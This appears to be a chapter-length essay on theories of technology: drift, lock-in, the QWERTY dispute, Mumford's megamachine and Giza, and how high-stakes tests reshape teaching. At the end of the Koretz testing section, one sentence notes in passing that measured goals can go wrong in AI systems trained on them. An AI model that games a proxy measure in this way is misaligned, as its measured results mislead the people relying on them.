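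Ellul had described the same linking of techniques, but Winner pointed out that people sometimes meet the requirements before the technology arrives. Governments of poorer countries studied what conditions industry needed in industrial countries and tried to create them in advance. The economist W. W. Rostow thought these conditions included a change of character, in which the warm family ties of traditional society would partly give way to impersonal judgements about how well people did their jobs. This imperative is much weaker than a turbine's need for steam. It is far from obvious that industry requires weaker family ties, and Italian family firms have run modern factories for generations.

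Winner thought that the imperative gains moral force when a technology supplies the necessities of life. Where people depend on electricity to cook and pump water, a proposal to stop building power stations sounds stupid or malicious. But the number of stations a country needs depends partly on a forecast, which can be wrong. In the early 1970s American utilities expected demand to go on doubling about every ten years, and they ordered nuclear reactors to meet it. After the oil price rise of 1973 demand grew much more slowly, and the utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors.

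### Technological drift

The electricity company wanted the tram line, but nobody wanted or even considered many of the effects of new technology. Technological drift is change that results from many separate innovations whose combined effects nobody foresaw or chose. Winner preferred this term to "determinism" because the process has no fixed destination.

Winner thought drift was a serious problem for the American theory of pluralism, which holds that people with a common interest will organise to defend it. They can organise only if they know in time that it is at stake. Residents of a quiet suburb will not campaign against the noise of aircraft that no airline has yet bought. By the time they form a group, the runway is in use and they can ask for little more than compensation. He called this politics "barndoor closure", because people shut the door after the horses have left.

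A group of experts that included Harvey Brooks and Herbert Simon had observed that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against a technological trend. As a remedy, they wanted government to involve many more people in assessing new technologies. Winner doubted that better research and more active interest groups would be enough. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995.

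Winner was doubtful because ignorance explains only some of the harm. Many pesticides had effects that surprised people, but anyone could have predicted that cities full of motor traffic would be noisy, and councils could have limited the noise before it damaged people's health. Winner described such consequences as "not not intended", because nobody had intended either to cause them or to prevent them.

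He went further and argued that, because people count on unplanned benefits, unplanned results of every kind have become part of what they intend. This is plausible for benefits, since investors in early computers were counting partly on uses nobody had yet thought of. It is much less plausible for harms, because a manufacturer who never thinks about the noise of his lorries has not accepted it in exchange for progress. More research would not help much, because the manufacturer could easily predict the noise but will have no reason to reduce it until a law or a lawsuit gives him one.

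### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

The snowmobile brought both requirements and drift to the Skolt herders. Pelto had lived among them since 1958, before the first machine arrived, and he returned repeatedly to record what changed. Rogers (1983) reported Pelto's main figures in *Diffusion of Innovations*. Herders in Sevettijärvi bought two snowmobiles in the winter of 1962–63, then three, five, eight and sixteen over the next four winters, for a total of 34. By 1971 almost all 72 households had at least one.

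Over the same period the average herd fell from 52 reindeer per household to 12, and about two-thirds of the households gave up herding. One family that had bought a snowmobile fairly early owned a third of all the reindeer. If the average covers all 72 households, the community had about 860 reindeer in 1971. That family owned nearly 290, and the 23 or so other households that still herded averaged about 25 each.

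A snowmobile cost about $1,000, and fuel and repairs cost another $425 a year. The Skolts had previously needed cash mainly for staples such as flour, sugar and tea, which they bought by selling surplus meat. Their herds now shrank because many Skolts slaughtered reindeer to pay for the machine and because frightened females bore fewer calves.

The snowmobile also needed mechanics, spare parts and credit. Helander-Renvall, in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, found that neighbouring Utsjoki, where herders first tried the machines, already had a repair garage, a mechanic in a nearby village and a bank that would lend to people without cash. Herders there were used to cars and outboard motors. These advantages help explain why the number of snowmobiles in the northern districts rose from 60 in 1963–64 to 335 a couple of years later.

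Winner took from Pelto's study a distinction between real choices and adaptive responses to new conditions. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened to someone who refused. The first buyers, mostly young and fairly wealthy, made a choice, because they could have kept their sledges without losing their living. The snowmobile was clearly attractive, since it cut a shopping trip to Norway from three days by reindeer sledge to five hours. Herders in the Muddusjärvi district also had a choice. Early in 1963 they were having trouble gathering their animals, so they hired men and machines from the Kaldoaivi district in Utsjoki, liked the results and bought their own machines.

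Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971) reported in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* that the early buyers gained an advantage that forced the other herders to buy a snowmobile or drop out. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by reindeer sledge was 70 years old, and he eventually bought one too. These later buyers were adapting, as were the families who slaughtered animals to pay for petrol and those who left herding because they could not pay. The reindeer went wild without anyone deciding that they should, and this made the change much harder to reverse. A herder who regretted buying a snowmobile could not simply return to his skis, because the tame animals he used to herd on skis were gone.

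Herders with snowmobiles still used different methods. In open country, Kaldoaivi herders used about 40 snowmobiles to hold six main roundups in the 1968–69 season, up from one or two in the past. Winner's description of the annual roundup as a single operation does not fit that district. In the forests further south, Skolt herders found it more practical to combine snowmobiles with dogs and men on skis.

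Pelto thought that the Skolts had never had a chance to study the snowmobile and decide together whether to accept it. They could not foresee its effects, and households were used to making their own decisions. Pelto's claim may be slightly too strong. By Helander-Renvall's account, the Kaldoaivi district bought two of the first machines in 1962 so that two herders could experiment with them. The district could presumably also have discussed sharing snowmobiles or restricting their use, but it had little reason to, because the early trials went well and the losses came later.

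The machine was not the only cause of the long decline in herding. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, found that reindeer had provided a living for the whole Skolt community of Sevettijärvi in 1951, but for only a quarter of it in 2002. By then Finland had begun to subsidise large herds while giving nothing to people with fewer than 80 reindeer, although 85 per cent of the local herders objected. Itkonen's figures for herd sizes imply that the community owned well over 3,000 reindeer in 2002, several times as many as in 1971. Most of the herders had not come back even though the reindeer had recovered, and equipment costs and subsidy rules explain this better than any lasting effect of engine noise on calving.

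### How large systems acquire momentum

Large systems are also hard to reverse, mostly because many people have a stake in them. Hughes showed this in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification from 1880 to 1930 that compared three cities with access to the same basic technology. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on the book, Chicago and Berlin relied on a few large power stations, while London had many small ones scattered across the city. Hughes attributed the difference partly to municipal boundaries and powers. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from about 1985, he explained that the British valued local government highly and protected it for years by rejecting large interregional systems. The resulting poor electricity supply held back London's industry.

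As an electric power system grows, it acquires what Hughes called momentum. Engineers spend years learning how to run it, manufacturers build factories to make its parts, and banks make loans that will be repaid only if the system keeps running. All of them then have ordinary reasons to oppose a change of direction. In his chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?*, Hughes concluded that society has more influence on a system when it is young, and that the balance reverses as the system matures. A determinist and a critic of determinism could therefore both be right about electricity if they were describing different decades.

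People also create momentum. In *Managing Change*, Hughes described consulting engineers who built regional power systems between 1910 and 1930, and who treated finance, new institutions and political power as ways to get their technology into use. The essay *Momentum* adds that large companies tend to buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Sperry encountered momentum from outside, because he rarely found an established manufacturer that would abandon a product line in which it had invested heavily. He therefore often had to create a new organisation to make and sell his inventions.

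A power system, like a moving body, keeps its momentum until some force acts on it. In 1926 Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid for Britain. Within about ten years the board had linked the most efficient stations, and north-east England had switched from 40 cycles per second to the national standard of 50. Britain replaced its old patchwork of systems once the state was willing to organise and finance the change.

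Japan never made such a change and still has two frequencies. In the 1890s Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles, and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. After the tsunami of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, companies in the west could send only about one gigawatt to the eastern grid, and Tokyo's suburbs had rolling blackouts. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that large systems can pass through all three phases in the title after gaining momentum, so even Japan's arrangement need not be permanent.

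### How a small lead becomes permanent

Neither of Japan's frequencies was clearly better. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows how accidents can settle such a contest. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because mechanics learn to repair it or manufacturers learn to make it cheaply.

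For people who prefer B, suppose A is worth *a* and B is worth *b* before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value. Once *n*A people have chosen A and *n*B have chosen B, A is worth *a* + *s* × *n*A to them and B is worth *b* + *s* × *n*B. A is therefore worth more when its lead, *n*A − *n*B, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. With *a* = 8, *b* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, the lead must exceed 4. For people who prefer A, suppose the starting values are reversed, with 10 for A and 8 for B.

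| Adopter | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 10.5 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 11.5 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 4 |
| 7 | A | 12.5 | 8.5 | A | 5 |
| 8 | B | 11 | 10.5 | A | 6 |

The eighth adopter prefers B but chooses A, and everyone who comes later will also choose A. This is lock-in: past adoption makes an alternative too difficult to adopt, even if it would have been better. If five people who preferred B had happened to arrive first, everyone after them would have chosen B.

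Until one technology is five ahead, the lead goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses. Each technology is equally likely to get that far first, and this takes 25 adopters on average. If every earlier adopter added only 0.1 to the value, the threshold would be 20 and lock-in would take 441 adopters on average. A weaker advantage from past adoption leaves the contest open for much longer.

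The model is a problem for Ellul's automatism of choice. Every adopter compares the two methods and picks the one that is better for him at the time, as Ellul expected, but the order in which adopters arrive, rather than the comparison, determines which method wins. The winner may even be worse for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, all the adopters have the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first of them and B only 4, so they choose A, and they go on choosing it as its value slowly rises. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 19 after the same number.

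Lock-in also becomes more expensive to undo as A's lead grows. A subsidy of just over half a unit is enough to persuade someone who prefers B to choose it when A leads by 5, but the subsidy has to exceed 8 units when A leads by 20. The British writer David Collingridge had described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a young technology cheaply but do not know what needs changing, and by the time they know, change has become expensive.

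Arthur's result depends on the assumption that nobody owns A or B, so no company cuts its price to win early customers. It also depends on adopters not looking ahead or agreeing on a choice. Finally, the model assumes that the advantage of past adoption keeps growing without limit, although in practice a tenth garage in a small town adds little to the first nine. If past adoption could never add more than 1.5 units to either technology, people who preferred B by 2 units would keep choosing it, and both technologies would survive.

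### The QWERTY dispute

Arthur used a model to show that lock-in can preserve an inferior technology, but we cannot learn from a model how often this happens. Economists have argued about this mostly using the example of the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout succeeded because of an early lead. Its designers had arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned this layout, so offices bought machines that had it, and typing schools then taught what the offices used. Later typewriters didn't jam in this way but kept the layout.

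In 1936, August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival keyboard that put the most common letters in the middle row. David cited US Navy experiments indicating that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If so, employers had lost money for decades by not switching.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found it very weak. The Navy's experimenters had not measured the retrained typists and the comparison group in the same way, and Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved. The results were quite different in a 1956 government study led by Earle Strong, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. When they trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists, the QWERTY typists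 improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had beaten many rival keyboards in the early market and in typing contests.

Strong's experiment was small too, but Liebowitz and Margolis were right that nobody had shown a large advantage for Dvorak. Later ergonomic studies mostly found an advantage of a few per cent. Someone who has never typed might reasonably choose Dvorak for that, while an experienced typist might not think it worth a month's practice. QWERTY would still be locked in, but little would be lost. David later replied that his main point had been that history matters, which can be true even when the outcome is efficient.

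The essay on Hughes gives the victory of VHS video recorders over Betamax as another example of momentum. This is not clear evidence of a bad outcome either, since the first VHS cassettes recorded for two hours, long enough for most films, while the first Betamax cassettes recorded for only one.

Nuclear reactors are a better candidate. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that reactors cooled by ordinary water got ahead because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, and that the experience gained with them kept them ahead of designs that might have been superior. If he was right, the trials that Ellul thought had eliminated the worse reactors were not a fair contest. But nobody can be sure that the rivals would have been better, because nobody spent as much on improving them. The same difficulty affects most attempts to count bad cases of lock-in.

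Liebowitz and Margolis argued on general grounds that such cases should be rare, because somebody could make money by helping people switch to a much better alternative. This is a good argument about keyboards, because an employer who pays for a better one also benefits from the faster typing. It is less convincing when a technology harms people other than its buyer. A Skolt herder who bought a snowmobile gained from it, while a neighbour on skis lost his livelihood, and no manufacturer could make a profit by restoring the neighbour's old way of life.

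Momentum and lock-in explain why a technology persists once people adopt it. They do not explain why the first adopters wanted it, since Arthur's model starts with people who already have preferences. They also do not explain the general direction of technical change, because the model would work just as well if A and B changed places. The economist Matt Clancy accepts that policy and accident can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones would appear eventually in almost any history. If he is right, something other than lock-in must explain why they appear.

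The same process could have made the town that lost its bus service depend on buses instead. If the first passengers to leave had stayed, builders would have had a reason to build houses near the stops, and a resident who preferred to drive might have found nowhere to park. To explain why so many towns chose cars, a historian would have to learn what the first drivers gained by switching and who paid for the roads.

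## Mumford's megamachine: people organised as parts

Mumford was interested in projects such as roads, which require someone with authority to order the work and assemble the builders. In his 1966 essay *The First Megamachine*, he argued that the kings of ancient Egypt organised such projects by inventing a machine made of people, which he called the megamachine. He believed that modern states had rebuilt it.

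### Why a workforce counts as a machine

Mumford insisted that he was using the word "machine" literally. He paraphrased a definition from the 1870s by the German engineer Franz Reuleaux, in which a machine is a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and perform work. A "resistant" part holds firm under load and so transmits force from one end to the other, as a steel rod does, or a line of men keeping hold of a rope.

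The builders of the Great Pyramid fit every part of the definition of a machine. Quarrymen cut the stone, haulers dragged it on sledges, and masons placed it. The haulers did not need to know the architect's plan, and if one fell ill, an overseer could replace him. Together the builders moved loads that no village could have moved, including a slab that Mumford put at fifty tons. Their accuracy impressed him even more. The sides of the base are about 755 feet long and, by his figures, differ by less than eight inches, although the builders had only ramps and levers.

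Reuleaux also required that the parts make determinate motions, a condition Mumford's paraphrase left out. A cylinder lets a piston move only up and down, but a hauler can drop the rope and go home. People become parts of a machine only if something constrains them as the cylinder constrains the piston, and much of Mumford's theory is about what constrained them.

### King, priests, scribes and soldiers

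A king whose subjects took him for a god headed the megamachine. Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, called kingship the prime mover, an engineer's term for a source of power such as a water wheel. He thought kingship grew out of an alliance between a hunting chieftain who exacted tribute and the keepers of an important shrine. The chieftain's armed men could watch only so many farmers at once. The priests gave people a reason to obey when no soldier was watching, because people who believed their own health depended on the king's would be afraid to defy him.

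Priests also kept the calendar and interpreted omens. In Mumford's view they had to keep this knowledge secret, because a diviner who was often wrong could seem infallible only as long as nobody else knew how to read entrails.

Scribes, messengers and gang bosses carried the king's orders further than his voice could reach. Such an official "originates nothing", Mumford wrote, but passes orders on unchanged. Written records let a superior compare what he had ordered with what had happened and find out who was responsible. The same officials collected grain as tax, stored it and handed it out. A hauler far from his own fields therefore had a reason to keep hauling, because the people who gave him orders also fed him. But no bureaucracy could supervise a thousand small workshops, each with its own customs and pride, so royal control was largely confined to big projects.

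Soldiers guarded the granaries and dealt with people who refused to work. Mumford thought that kings could not have managed without torture and execution, but that force alone would never have been enough.

Each group depended on the others, so the whole arrangement was fragile. Mumford compared it to an army that scatters when its chain of command breaks. If the king lost a war, or his subjects lost their faith in him, people would regroup in smaller units or go their own ways. He believed that a revolt had caused such a collapse in Egypt soon after the great pyramids were built. But the Old Kingdom lasted nearly four centuries after Khufu, who commissioned the Great Pyramid, which is longer than "soon" suggests. Mumford's witness to the revolt was Ipuwer, who complained that the secrets of the temple lay bare, but many Egyptologists now read his lament as literature from a later period.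 They also blame the collapse on low Nile floods and provincial governors who had grown too powerful. Mumford may have been right that people lost their faith, but failed harvests could have been the reason.

### What archaeologists found at Giza

Mumford rated the pyramid workforce at 100,000 manpower, or roughly 10,000 horsepower. The 100,000 figure almost certainly goes back to the Greek historian Herodotus, who heard it from his guides about 2,000 years after the pyramids were built, as Hawass and Lehner (1997) explain in *Builders of the Pyramids*. They thought 20,000 was closer to recent estimates. Lehner, whose team has excavated at Giza since 1988, gives a range of 20,000 to 30,000 in ROST Architects' *Interview with Mark Lehner*.

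Vaclav Smil, who studies energy, used physics to calculate a lower figure in IEEE Spectrum (2020). The pyramid weighs about 6.75 million tonnes and its centre of mass is a quarter of the way up, at about 37 metres, so lifting the stone took about 2.4 trillion joules. If a labourer does 450,000 joules of useful work a day, that comes to 5.3 million days of work, or about 900 men working 300 days a year for twenty years. Smil added about 900 more to place and smooth the stones, and about 1,500 to quarry them. He then doubled the total to cover transport, planning, housing and cooking, which gave fewer than 7,000 people.

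Mumford's figure of 100,000 could be right as a count of everyone who served in a year. He wrote that officials drafted farmers at quarterly intervals. If 100,000 men each served for three months, only 25,000 were at work at any time, which is within Lehner's range. But his horsepower figure is too high, because it assumes that all 100,000 hauled at the same time. At his rate of a tenth of a horsepower per man, 25,000 men supply 2,500 horsepower, about as much as one diesel locomotive.

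Horsepower is a poor measure of the achievement. A 10,000-horsepower engine could have done all the lifting in Smil's calculation in about 90 hours. The builders took around twenty years, so they were not short of raw power. The hard part was cutting 2.6 million cubic metres of stone, dragging it to the site, fitting it together and keeping everyone fed. That is a problem of organisation, which is what Mumford wanted to explain, and his argument works nearly as well with 7,000 workers as with 100,000.

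Excavators have confirmed much of what Mumford wrote about how the workers were organised. Lehner's team uncovered blocks of long, narrow barracks, each with room for about forty people to sleep and a small house at the back, probably for an overseer. Dozens of bakeries and a royal storehouse with thirty silos stood nearby. In 2013 the French Egyptologist Pierre Tallet found papyri on the Red Sea coast that include the log of an inspector named Merer, whose crew shipped limestone to Khufu's pyramid. Egyptian scribes wrote the word for such a crew with the sign for a cattle hobble, a rope that ties several calves together so that they all move at once, which fits Mumford's idea of workers as parts of a machine.

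The evidence about food fits Mumford's account less well. Smithsonian Magazine reports an estimate that the settlement had enough cattle, sheep and goats to give 6,000 to 7,000 people meat every day. Shaw (2003), in *Who Built the Pyramids?*, therefore describes the workers as privileged, not as slaves. The haulers were not anonymous either. Lehner has evidence that each barracks housed men from one home district, and The Jerusalem Post describes red-ochre marks above the King's Chamber that record the gangs' names and the number of days they worked. Hawass goes furthest, writing that Egyptians built the pyramids out of love and deep religious conviction, without forced labour.

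Good meals do not show that the men were free to leave, since armies feed conscripts too. Hawass relies on the tombs of workmen at Giza, which are probably better evidence about permanent craftsmen than about farmers who hauled stone for three months and went home. His emphasis on religion also supports Mumford, who always said that the system depended on belief. Two of Mumford's other claims are weaker. He described the labourers as "dumb hands" without a trace of initiative, which is hard to reconcile with gangs that signed their work. He also thought that modern rulers were the first to rely on rewards, but the pharaoh's officials seem to have been handing out beef 4,500 years ago.

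### Two kinds of technology

*Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) had already placed these royal projects in a longer history. Mumford argued that two kinds of technology had coexisted since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics are small in scale, depend mainly on human skill and animal power, and remain under the direction of the craftsman or farmer who uses them. Authoritarian technics are large, centralised and controlled from the top. He considered the first kind weak but durable and the second powerful but unstable. If a king lost his throne, for example, his pyramid would probably be left unfinished, while a potter could go on working.

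For most of history, authoritarian technics interfered little with most people's lives. About nine in ten people worked on the land, and even Roman emperors let conquered peoples manage much of their religion and government once they had paid their taxes. Mumford feared that modern technology would end this independence.

Modern devices are often hard to classify using Mumford's distinction. A seamstress who works at home chooses what to sew and when, but her electric sewing machine depends on a grid that engineers run from a distant control room. The distinction is more useful for asking who can make decisions about a system than for classifying household devices.

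### The megamachine rebuilt

Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, thought that war had brought the megamachine back. His main example was the United States building the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The president took the part of the king, a secret enclave of scientists acted as the priesthood, and the bureaucracy, the armed forces and industry all grew enormously. The comparison is strongest on secrecy. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted the dials on machines that separated uranium, and most of them learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima. They came close to working as machine parts, and in one trial they produced more than the scientists did, reportedly because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small irregularities.

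In Mumford's account, the threat of another war held the megamachine together after the Second World War. Universities and manufacturers that would normally have acted independently now had the same funder. Mumford was careless with figures here too. He wrote that the United States had spent $35 billion on atomic energy over twenty years, and that this exceeded its entire military spending in the Second World War, which was actually around $300 billion.

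Mumford observed that Stalin's purges kept destroying the technicians, bureaucrats and scientists the Soviet system needed, which made terror a bad way to run an industrial state. Western countries had a more effective method, which he had called a "magnificent bribe" in 1964. Everyone may have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities once available only to a few. In return, people must want only what the system provides and take it in the amounts the system requires.

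Mumford's examples in 1970 included refrigerators, cars, telephones and washing machines. He objected to the terms on which these things came. The historian Zachary Loeb points out in Real Life's *The Magnificent Bribe* that Mumford did not want people to reject such things out of hand, and that he flew on planes and telephoned his friends himself.

A bribe normally comes from somebody who wants to buy obedience, but Mumford's argument doesn't require that intention. A manufacturer of washing machines only wants to make a profit, and his customer wants to save a day's scrubbing. The argument requires only that her comfort now depends on steady wages and cheap electricity, which gives her a reason to vote against anyone who might endanger them. The strength of that reason is doubtful, because many of the young Americans who protested against the Vietnam War had grown up in homes with every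 appliance on Mumford's list.

### From bribe to blackmail

Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, argues that the bribe has largely succeeded. A bribe draws people in while a technology is new. Once they know its faults, they stay because they would lose too much by leaving, which Loeb calls blackmail. Early Facebook users joined expecting to gain something, but later they had much to lose by leaving because so many people they knew were there. Loeb quotes the media scholar José van Dijck, who wrote of social media that "the norm is stronger than the law". He also cites Laura Portwood-Stacer, who studied people who abstain from Facebook and found that some people would lose too much by abstaining.

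Suppose thirty families have children in the same class and one parent sends out the notices. When only ten families use a messaging app, she sends each notice both on the app and by e-mail. When twenty-seven use it, she stops sending e-mails, and the other three families miss the message about the school trip. They now need the app to get notices they used to receive without it, even though the app itself has not improved.

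"Blackmail" is too strong a word, because nobody threatened these families. Much the same process stranded people without cars when the bus company cut its service. Mumford thought that the megamachine's lasting achievement was the myth that it was irresistible and also "ultimately beneficent" to those who did not oppose it. The process described here adds to his account because it works even on people who have stopped believing that myth. A parent can consider the app thoroughly harmful and still install it. Loeb adds that people who move to a rival platform have not really refused anything, since they are still choosing from what the system offers.

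### Too little or too much

Mumford's theory may cover almost anything if it covers both Khufu's haulers and Facebook's users. If a megamachine is just a large organisation with specialised jobs and a chain of command, every railway is one and Mumford has told us very little. But he claimed far too much if he meant that an entire society runs as a single machine for its rulers' purposes. In 1971, a year after his second volume came out, Congress refused to go on paying for the supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted, a check on his power that pharaohs did not face.

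Mumford could answer that his theory, unlike a list of large organisations, predicts that a megamachine will collapse when people stop accepting its authority, even if its weapons and stores are intact. Something like this happened in Moscow in August 1991, the year after he died. The leaders of a coup nominally had the army and the secret police on their side, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament for them, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of the year. The case shows that a well-armed hierarchy can fail because its members will not carry out orders. But years of economic failure had helped to destroy people's belief in the Soviet Union, so it does not show that belief matters more than material conditions.

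The theory is weaker on why anyone builds a megamachine. Winner noticed that Mumford often explained this by greed, pride and the hunger for power, as if human character had a permanent flaw. But many peoples have lived without any urge towards unlimited technology, so a trait that all human beings share cannot explain what only some societies do. Winner was right, but this is a limited problem for the theory, because a few ambitious rulers can start a megamachine if they have scribes, granaries and soldiers, and Mumford did explain how they obtained those.

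In November 1970 a historian reviewing the second volume for The New York Review of Books complained that Mumford blamed the arrogance of scientists for what were really social and political decisions. It would be pointless to blame farmers for worsening the slump of the 1930s by unloading crops on a glutted market, because no single farmer could have changed much by holding back. Scientists are in a similar position. If the most conscientious ones resigned, the reviewer expected less critical people to take over the work. He also found no account of how to get rid of the system. Mumford ended the book by promising that the gates of the technocratic prison "will open automatically" as soon as people choose to walk out, which the reviewer found unconvincing even as rhetoric.

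### Where the process would stop

The promise does at least commit Mumford to a condition under which the system would stop, and Ellul hardly has one. Ellul's specialists would carry on comparing methods even if every king and president disappeared. Mumford's megamachine has rulers who want something they can get only if a great many other people obey, so it stops if enough of those people refuse.

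Mumford did not always hold this view. In 1964 he wrote that the centre of authority now lay "in the system itself", even in dictatorships, and that the technical elite had become prisoners of the organisation they had invented. This is very close to Ellul's position. By 1970 he had again found a visible ruler, the American president, and he predicted that a central computer would eventually take the president's place. But he presented the 1964 essay as a warning, not a forecast, and in 1970 he denied that the computer's rule was certain. In both versions, people can still refuse unless machines take over their work, which he thought automation had already begun to make possible.

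How many people have to refuse depends on what is keeping them in. Belief can collapse quickly, because everyone who doubts in public makes it safer for the next person to do so. A bribe stops working when the goods stop arriving. Punishment and Loeb's blackmail are harder to overcome, because they fall hardest on whoever refuses first. A family that deletes the app alone misses the school trip, but if fifteen of the twenty-seven families delete it in the same week, the parent who sends the notices has to go back to e-mail, and the fifteen lose almost nothing by leaving. The gates therefore open only when people leave in large numbers and at about the same time. Mumford mostly offered a spontaneous change of mind, which gives no one a way to know when the others are leaving.

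## Winner's reverse adaptation: how ends come to fit the means

The parent who installs an app to get school notices has changed only how she gets them. Winner thought that technology can also change what people want. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It reverses the ordinary view of tools, because people start with the tool and revise their purpose to suit it.

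In Winner's comparison, the car still has a driver, so someone is in charge, but the driver's relationship with the car is no longer what people expect. Most people do not direct the technologies they use. A power company's customers, for example, enjoy the electricity without choosing the company's goals or helping to design its grid. Winner called this "utilization" because it covers only the last stage of what people normally mean by using something.

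### How people's aims change

Efficiency, speed and exact measurement are sensible standards in a factory. Winner argued that people who have to meet them at work begin to apply them to everything else. His example was the popularity of Evelyn Wood's speed-reading courses, which taught students to take in more words per minute. Nietzsche had advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read, which is inefficient only if the purpose of reading is to absorb information.

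The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans, described a similar change within the personality. He argued that the part of the mind that solves problems and keeps control comes to dominate playfulness, fantasy and feeling. Winner conceded that people might keep the standards of work out of the rest of their lives, but he thought this would take heroic effort. Many people seem to manage it with less, such as an accountant who plays the piano for pleasure in the evening. This part of Winner's theory is only a plausible guess, because he did not compare people in technical jobs with anyone else.

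Winner had a better argument about general aims such as health or comfort. People take these aims for granted, so they rarely discuss them and instead work on finding means. The aim then turns into a need for a particular product. Someone who wants to talk to distant friends needs a telephone, and therefore a company to maintain the exchanges and cables. Winner wrote that whenever he switched on his electric typewriter, he voted for everything that Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, had built. "Voted" is too strong, since he would have been as happy with anyone else's electricity, but he did have a reason to oppose whatever might interrupt the supply.

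Measurement changes aims too. People need to measure results to find out how well a method is working, and every measure leaves something out. Winner's example was American college entrance tests, which then consisted of multiple-choice questions that a computer could mark. Many pupils spent much of their last school year practising for them. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers expected schools to stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it.

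Teachers have an incentive to drop untested topics. Suppose a mathematics course has 60 topics and the test covers 40 of them. A teacher with 120 lessons can give two to each topic, or she can drop the 20 untested topics and give three to each of the others. If she drops them, her pupils' scores will rise, but the pupils will know nothing about a third of the course, and nobody will notice unless they take a different test.

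### What happened when pupils took a different test

For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave pupils in a large, poor US city district a test that their teachers had no reason to prepare them for. The district published its schools' results, and people there regarded the district's test as high-stakes. Until 1986 its third-graders took a commercial test that the researchers called Test C, and from 1987 they took a newer one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests, but by then teachers had spent four years getting used to Test B.

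The table gives the results for the median school as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at that time of year, and 0.1 represents a month of schooling.

| Subject | Test C in 1986 | Test B in 1990 | Test C in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The district's own mathematics results suggested that schools were doing as well as in 1986, but scores on the test it had stopped using had fallen by about four months. In 1990, the gap between the two tests was about six months after the researchers adjusted for Test C's older and easier national average. In five of the 36 schools, the gap was a year or more.

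The pupils might not have tried hard on a test that did not count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 136 pupils a second version of Test B a few weeks after the real one. Their median scores were within a month of the district's, so effort was probably not the explanation, although practice could have hidden some lack of effort. The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same material as Test B with different kinds of question. They first tried it in two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty. The 707 pupils who took the mathematics version still scored 15 percentile points lower than on Test B. In reading, the difference was 7 points.

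The reading scores fit the theory less well. They fell sharply when the district introduced Test B and hardly recovered, and in 1990 the median school did about as well on one test as on the other. If teachers were drilling their pupils for the reading test, the drilling did little to raise scores.

A critical essay, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the study covered one unidentified district and unidentified tests. The complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the work, but the secrecy had a reason, since another district had pulled out weeks before the testing for fear of political trouble. Koretz and Sheila Barron later compared gains directly in Kentucky, where the state paid or penalised schools according to its own test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average pupil above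 roughly 77 per cent of the earlier group. Kentucky's fourth-graders made no gain on a federal test that had no consequences for schools.

These results are good evidence that teachers changed what they taught, but they don't show that teachers changed what they wanted. A teacher may think the test is silly and drill her pupils anyway, because her head teacher will judge her by the results. Winner allowed for this. He thought instrumental standards can prevail either by altering people's personalities or by leaving them in situations where nothing else counts. The difference matters for anyone who wants to reverse the process. A teacher who dislikes drilling will stop when the district stops publishing scores, but one who has come to equate scores with education will carry on. Measured goals can go wrong even when nobody's values change, as they also can in AI systems that developers train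 on them.

### Why managers of large systems try to control goals

Winner argued that the people who run very large systems come to see other people's free choice of goals as a danger. A large system has many parts that depend on one another, and it depends on other systems for things like fuel and transport. A failure anywhere can stop the rest, so managers try to control whatever the system depends on. Control on this scale requires plans that run years ahead and commit a great deal of money, and anyone who can change the system's goals can wreck those plans.

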